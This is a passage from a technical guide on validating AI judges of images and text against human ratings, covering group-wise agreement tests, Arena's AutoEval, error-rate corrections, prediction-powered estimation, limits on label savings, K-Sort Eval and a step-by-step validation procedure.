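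Omar and colleagues reply that this is the right behaviour when the aim is to measure what people have in common. If different perspectives matter, they suggest running the test separately within each group and requiring the judge to pass in all of them. They tried this on DICES-350, a dataset of people's safety ratings for chatbot conversations, with 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed when the panels came from all raters. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed in every group, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters.

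This is useful evidence that a pooled test can hide a judge's failure in one group, but it doesn't prove that the three judges misrepresent Latinx raters. A judge can also fail because the data are too noisy to show that it is good enough. If a valid judge had a 95% chance of passing each test and the tests were independent, it would pass all 13 only about half the time. Bad luck is less likely because all three judges failed in the same group, although that group's ratings may have been harder to test against. Alpha among all the raters was only 0.20, at the bottom of the recommended range.

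Testing by group requires at least three labels per item from each group, which is expensive. It also works only if the developer knows which groups matter. People who prefer muted colours or abstract pictures may not share an age or a gender, so demographic groups could miss them. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test for such cases, which also fails a judge if it raises agreement by more than the margin. A judge that always follows an 80% majority would probably fail it. A judge that was more accurate than people would probably fail too, so this version suits questions of taste better than questions with a correct answer.

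If the majority prefers one image generator and the minority prefers another, any single ranking will be wrong for one of the groups, however carefully it is tested. A developer who wants to represent both groups needs a separate ranking for each, and human ratings from each group to check it against.

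## Choosing the measure that fits the use

A developer who knows how closely people agree with one another still has to choose which of the judge's figures to compare with the human figures. The choice depends on how the judge will be used. The table covers four common uses.

| Use | Decisive measure | Secondary measure | Misleading measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Share of pairs of systems in the human order, split by the size of the gap | Agreement on single items, which helps to show how many items the judge needs | One rank correlation over systems of very different quality |
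| Picking the best output for one prompt | Recovery on realistic sets of candidates | Correlation or pairwise accuracy within prompts | Pooled correlation, or accuracy on a general benchmark |
| Labelling single items | Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, by category | Cohen's kappa, or the average offset for scores | Percentage agreement when one label is common |
| Studying whether a model shares human taste | Within-category correlation with the average of several people, next to a held-out person's | The same figures by criterion and by group of people | A matching ranking of systems |

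### Ranking systems

Someone who ranks image generators mainly wants to know which of two is better, so the most direct check is how many pairs of generators the judge orders the same way humans do. Wei and Jia favour this measure over Pearson's r, partly because it is easier to interpret. Splitting the pairs by the gap between their human scores makes the measure more useful, because putting two nearly equal generators in the wrong order does little harm.

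The strongest published case for this use is AutoEval, which Arena added to its leaderboards on 30 July 2026. Human votes on a new model take days to accumulate, while AutoEval produces a provisional score in under an hour. It uses a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of its users' votes to predict which output people will prefer. The new model answers real prompts from the site that another model has already answered, and AutoEval scores both answers. It then converts the difference in scores into a fractional vote, much as Soft-Elo does, while the other models keep their human votes.

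To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and rated more than 40 models that came out later. The ranking correlation with live human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval chose the better model over 90% of the time when two models were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. When two models are within 5 points, the confidence intervals from the human votes overlap, so there is no meaningful order to reproduce.

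These gaps are small. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of direct comparisons, and getting the order of one such pair right with 95% probability would take about 3,300 human votes. The results by gap are also more informative than the 0.98, which depends on how widely the models vary in quality. But if the 90% covers all pairs more than 10 points apart, all the mistakes were on pairs 10 to 15 points apart, and accuracy on those pairs could be well below 90%.

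Arena was reporting on its own product, and it trained and tested the reward model on votes from the same site. Because the test used later models, it is a fair test of how well the reward model predicts Arena's leaderboard, but it doesn't show that the reward model would agree with other people. Any habit it learned from Arena's voters would count as accuracy. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for May 2026 describes two such habits in votes from one part of the site. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena corrects its ratings for both. A reward model that scores answers one at a time can't learn the first habit, but it might learn the second if it sees the earlier conversation.

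The correlation and the results by gap are for text models. Arena uses the same method for image generators, with a reward model trained on more than 3 million human preferences, but reports no ranking correlation for them. It reports only that the reward model beat the next best one of its type by more than nine points on a public benchmark. That result concerns single comparisons, so it is weak evidence that AutoEval ranks image generators as well as it ranks text models.

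### Picking the best output for one prompt

When a judge chooses which of four pictures to show a user, the most direct measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves. The test pictures should come from the same generator, with the same settings, as the pictures the judge will see in use.

A general benchmark is a poor substitute for testing a scorer on its intended use. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two small scorers with almost the same accuracy on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%). On a second benchmark, the first scorer was 6.4 points worse at detecting hallucinations and 6.6 points better on reasoning. Across eight tests of choosing among captions or answers to questions, a scorer's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it improved the choice. The set of candidates mattered more, especially whether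 the most common answer was usually right. When it was, a simple vote among the candidates was hard to improve on.

A set of pictures has no most common answer, but the candidates still matter. If a generator produces four nearly identical pictures, even a perfect choice will improve the result very little. It therefore helps to report the size of the possible improvement along with the share of it that the judge recovers. A judge that recovers 60% of a large improvement may be worth using, but one that recovers 90% of a negligible improvement is not.

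### Labelling single items

Suppose a shop screens 10,000 product pictures, of which 500 are unusable. Its judge rejects 400 of the bad pictures and 380 of the 9,500 good ones. It agrees with people on 95.2% of the pictures, barely more than the 95% that accepting every picture would give. But it lets through a fifth of the bad pictures, and almost half of the pictures it rejects are fine.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If staff review every rejected picture, catching 400 bad ones may be worth 380 unnecessary reviews. But the same judge could be unusable if the shop deletes rejected pictures automatically. Kappa is about 0.60 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

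Known error rates can also correct a total. The judge rejected 7.8% of the pictures. If a human check has shown that it rejects 80% of bad pictures and 4% of good ones, then

true share of bad pictures = (0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.05

This is the 1978 Rogan–Gladen correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a more elaborate method that also uses the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, with a version for judges whose accuracy varies between parts of the data. For example, if the judge rejects 2% of good photographs and 20% of good diagrams, a batch with more diagrams would need a different correction.

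Corrections of this kind don't fix the individual labels. The shop would learn that about 500 pictures are bad, but the judge would still have let 100 of them through.

### Studying whether a model shares human taste

A researcher who wants to know whether a model likes the same pictures as people should compare both the model's ratings and those of a held-out person with the average ratings of several other people, on pictures of the same kind. This requires several ratings of each picture or pair. Parthasarathy and colleagues note that the existing sets of paired images they reviewed had no repeated ratings of the same pair, so they collected their own.

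A reward model trained on millions of human votes may predict human choices better than a general-purpose model, which would make it more useful for ranking systems. Its success would show that models can learn human taste from votes, but it would be little evidence of whether they come to share that taste without such training.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

More verdicts reduce a judge's random error but not its systematic error, or bias. Wei and Jia separated the two for older automatic metrics, using 1,324 pairs of translation systems. BERTScore, the most accurate of the five metrics they compared, chose the wrong system on 10.2% of pairs, and bias accounted for 8.6 of those 10.2 percentage points. Human judgments were assumed to be unbiased but had more random error. A metric could therefore be more accurate than a small sample of human judgments, especially when two systems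 were close in quality.

Prediction-powered estimation combines the two sources. A judge assesses a large set of items, and people also label a small random sample. The sample shows how far the judge's average is from the human one, and the method corrects the judge's result accordingly:

corrected result = H + λ(J − j)

H is the human average on the small sample, j is the judge's average on the same items, and J is the judge's average on the large set. The weight λ sets how much the judge's verdicts count. The result is H when λ = 0 and J plus the full correction, H − j, when λ = 1.

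Suppose a judge compares generators X and Y on 5,000 prompts and picks X on 56%. On another 200 randomly chosen prompts, the judge picks X 114 times (57%), but people pick X 96 times (48%). With λ = 1, the corrected win rate for X is 48 + (56 − 57) = 47%.

The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones:

λ = covariance of human and judge verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of judge verdicts)

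Here n is the number of items with human labels and N is the number with only the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge and people disagree on 34 of the 200 prompts, with the judge choosing X on 26 of them and Y on 8. The best weight is then about 0.65, and X's corrected win rate is 47.3%.

| Method | X's win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 prompts | 56.0% | ±1.4 points |
| People alone, 200 prompts | 48.0% | ±6.9 points |
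| Combined, best weight | 47.3% | ±5.2 points |

The judge alone gives a confident result that the human labels contradict. After the correction, the two generators are too close to tell which is better. A margin of 5.2 points would have required about 350 human labels without the judge, so using it reduced the number of human labels by about 150.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi apply the method to scores using the difference between the two systems' scores on each prompt. The human and judge scores don't need to share a scale. Even a judge whose differences tend to run opposite to the human ones can help, because λ then becomes negative. For small samples, where the usual margins of error are unreliable, they propose a permutation test, which doesn't assume that the estimate is normally distributed.

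The correction works only if the labelled items are a random sample of the items the result covers. If people label only the pairs on which the judge was uncertain, H − j will reflect only those pairs. The sample must also include the systems being compared, since the judge may overrate one and underrate another.

### Why the saving is limited

With plenty of judge verdicts, using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between judge and human verdicts. If two systems are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in each direction, that correlation is 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of verdicts on which the judge agrees with people.

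| Agreement with people | Correlation | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 64% |

In tests by Li, Qu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 8B reached 83.9% agreement with human judgments on image editing and 60.5% on image generation. At those rates, using the model would reduce the human labels needed to compare two image editors by about 46%, but those needed to compare two image generators by only 4%.

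*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a general limit on how many human labels a judge can save when verdicts are yes-or-no. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the system being evaluated succeeds, then no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box and picks the items to label at random can save more than half of the human labels.

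Suppose a generator produces acceptable pictures for 900 of 1,000 prompts, and the judge is also right 90% of the time. Then 100 pictures are bad, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the most helpful case, it catches all 100 bad pictures and wrongly rejects 100 good ones. Half of its rejections are still wrong, and the squared correlation is 0.44, so it saves at most 44% of the labels. A judge that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time but saves no labels. As the generator and the judge improve together, the maximum saving approaches 50% but never exceeds it.

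Dorner and colleagues then estimated the most expert labels a judge could save on two text benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 saved less than half of the labels for each of the six models it judged. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers increased the saving, but it stayed below half when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are from 2023 and 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

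The limit can be higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to three-quarters of the labels. Dorner and colleagues consider this plausible when a task is much easier to judge than to do, or when there is abundant data for training a specialised judge. For example, checking a picture for a sixth finger may be easier than drawing a hand, and Arena has millions of votes to train on. A developer with a general-purpose judge and a strong new generator can expect a smaller saving.

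### Correcting a judge of images and video

*K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses existing human votes to correct a model judge without collecting new ones. The votes come from K-Sort Arena, a website where people rank the outputs of four image or video generators for the same prompt. To rate a new generator, the method has it produce an output for one of those prompts, and the judge ranks that output together with the original four. GPT-4o judges images and Qwen-VL-Max judges videos.

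The method then checks how well the judge's order for the four older outputs matches the human order. A good match gives the judge's ranking more influence on the new generator's rating:

new rating = w × (rating after the judge's verdict) + (1 − w) × (rating before it)

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−5ρ))

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation between the judge's order and the human order. The weight w is 0.99 when the orders are identical, so the verdict counts almost in full, and 0.01 when they are opposite. When the orders are unrelated, w is 0.5, so even a ranking that looks like guesswork has half of its normal effect.

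The method chooses each new prompt so that the older generators are close in strength to the new one but different from one another. It stops when the rating is certain enough, which took fewer than 90 prompts in 91% of the image tests and 93% of the video tests.

| Generator | Rank by human votes | Judge with correction | Judge without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (images) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
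| CogVideoX-5b (video) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With the correction, the judge's ranks also matched the human ranks for four other image generators. For FLUX.1-dev, clear instructions mattered at least as much as the correction, since it fell to ninth when the judge's prompt lacked the detailed criteria.

However, the tests were favourable to the method. Li, Li and colleagues kept only votes whose order correlated above 0.75 with K-Sort Arena's overall leaderboard. With four outputs and no ties, each vote they kept either matched the leaderboard or swapped one pair of adjacent outputs. They then measured success against the same leaderboard, using generators it already ranked.

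The correction also checks the judge only on the older outputs. A judge that overrates the new generator's style can still rank the four older outputs perfectly, and its verdict will then get almost full weight. Prediction-powered estimation avoids this problem because people label some of the new generator's own outputs. K-Sort Eval therefore suits a quick provisional rank better than a final comparison with a close rival.

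### A validation procedure

The following steps apply to all four uses, although the measures and the number of labels differ.

1. Fix the use, and decide in advance what result would be good enough. For a leaderboard, that might be the right order on 95% of pairs of systems separated by more than a chosen gap. Choose the judge's prompt on a separate set of items, so that the final test doesn't reward a lucky choice.

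2. Sample items by category from the material that the judge will assess. A good result elsewhere may not carry over. *DynEval* (2026) reports that the evaluator from GenEval 2, a test for image generators, correlated with people at about 0.71 on its own benchmark but at only 0.39 to 0.60 on three others. At 80% accuracy, 200 pairs in a category give a margin of about 5.5 percentage points, and 50 pairs give about 11. If rare categories get extra items, weight the overall figure to restore their normal share.

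3. Collect several human labels for each item. Three are enough to start measuring disagreement, but a study of taste needs more, particularly if it compares groups of people. For ranking systems, it is usually more efficient to label more items once each and collect repeated labels on only some of them.

4. Measure how far people agree in each category, and compare the judge and a held-out person with the same human average. A formal test such as AltRA-Test can then show whether the judge could replace a person. If people barely agree, collect more labels per item or limit the claim to rankings of systems.

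5. Report the global figure and the within-category figures, each with an interval. A correlation of 0.70 on 100 pictures has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.79. If several pictures share a prompt, calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts, because pictures for the same prompt are not independent. For ratings of new systems, conformal intervals can also cover the judge's systematic error.

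6. Check the direction of the errors. Compare the share of each system's wins that the judge reverses, and look separately at systems from the judge's own family. For labels, compare wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Agreement with a second judge doesn't replace this step. Han and Kim found that three judges from different companies all contradicted the human voter on 15.8% of comparisons, when independent errors would have produced 3.5%. Unusual votes may explain part of that.

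7. Repeat the check when the systems, the judge or the material changes. *EPIC* (2026) gives an example from GenEval, an older automatic test of whether pictures match their prompts. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures from one new method that GenEval had marked wrong, and it judged 190 of them (83.7%) to be right. A model did the re-examination and looked only at failures, so this isn't an error rate for the whole test. But it suggests that GenEval had become too unreliable to compare strong new generators. A small random sample of human labels for each new system would reveal such a problem early, and the same labels could then correct the judge's result.
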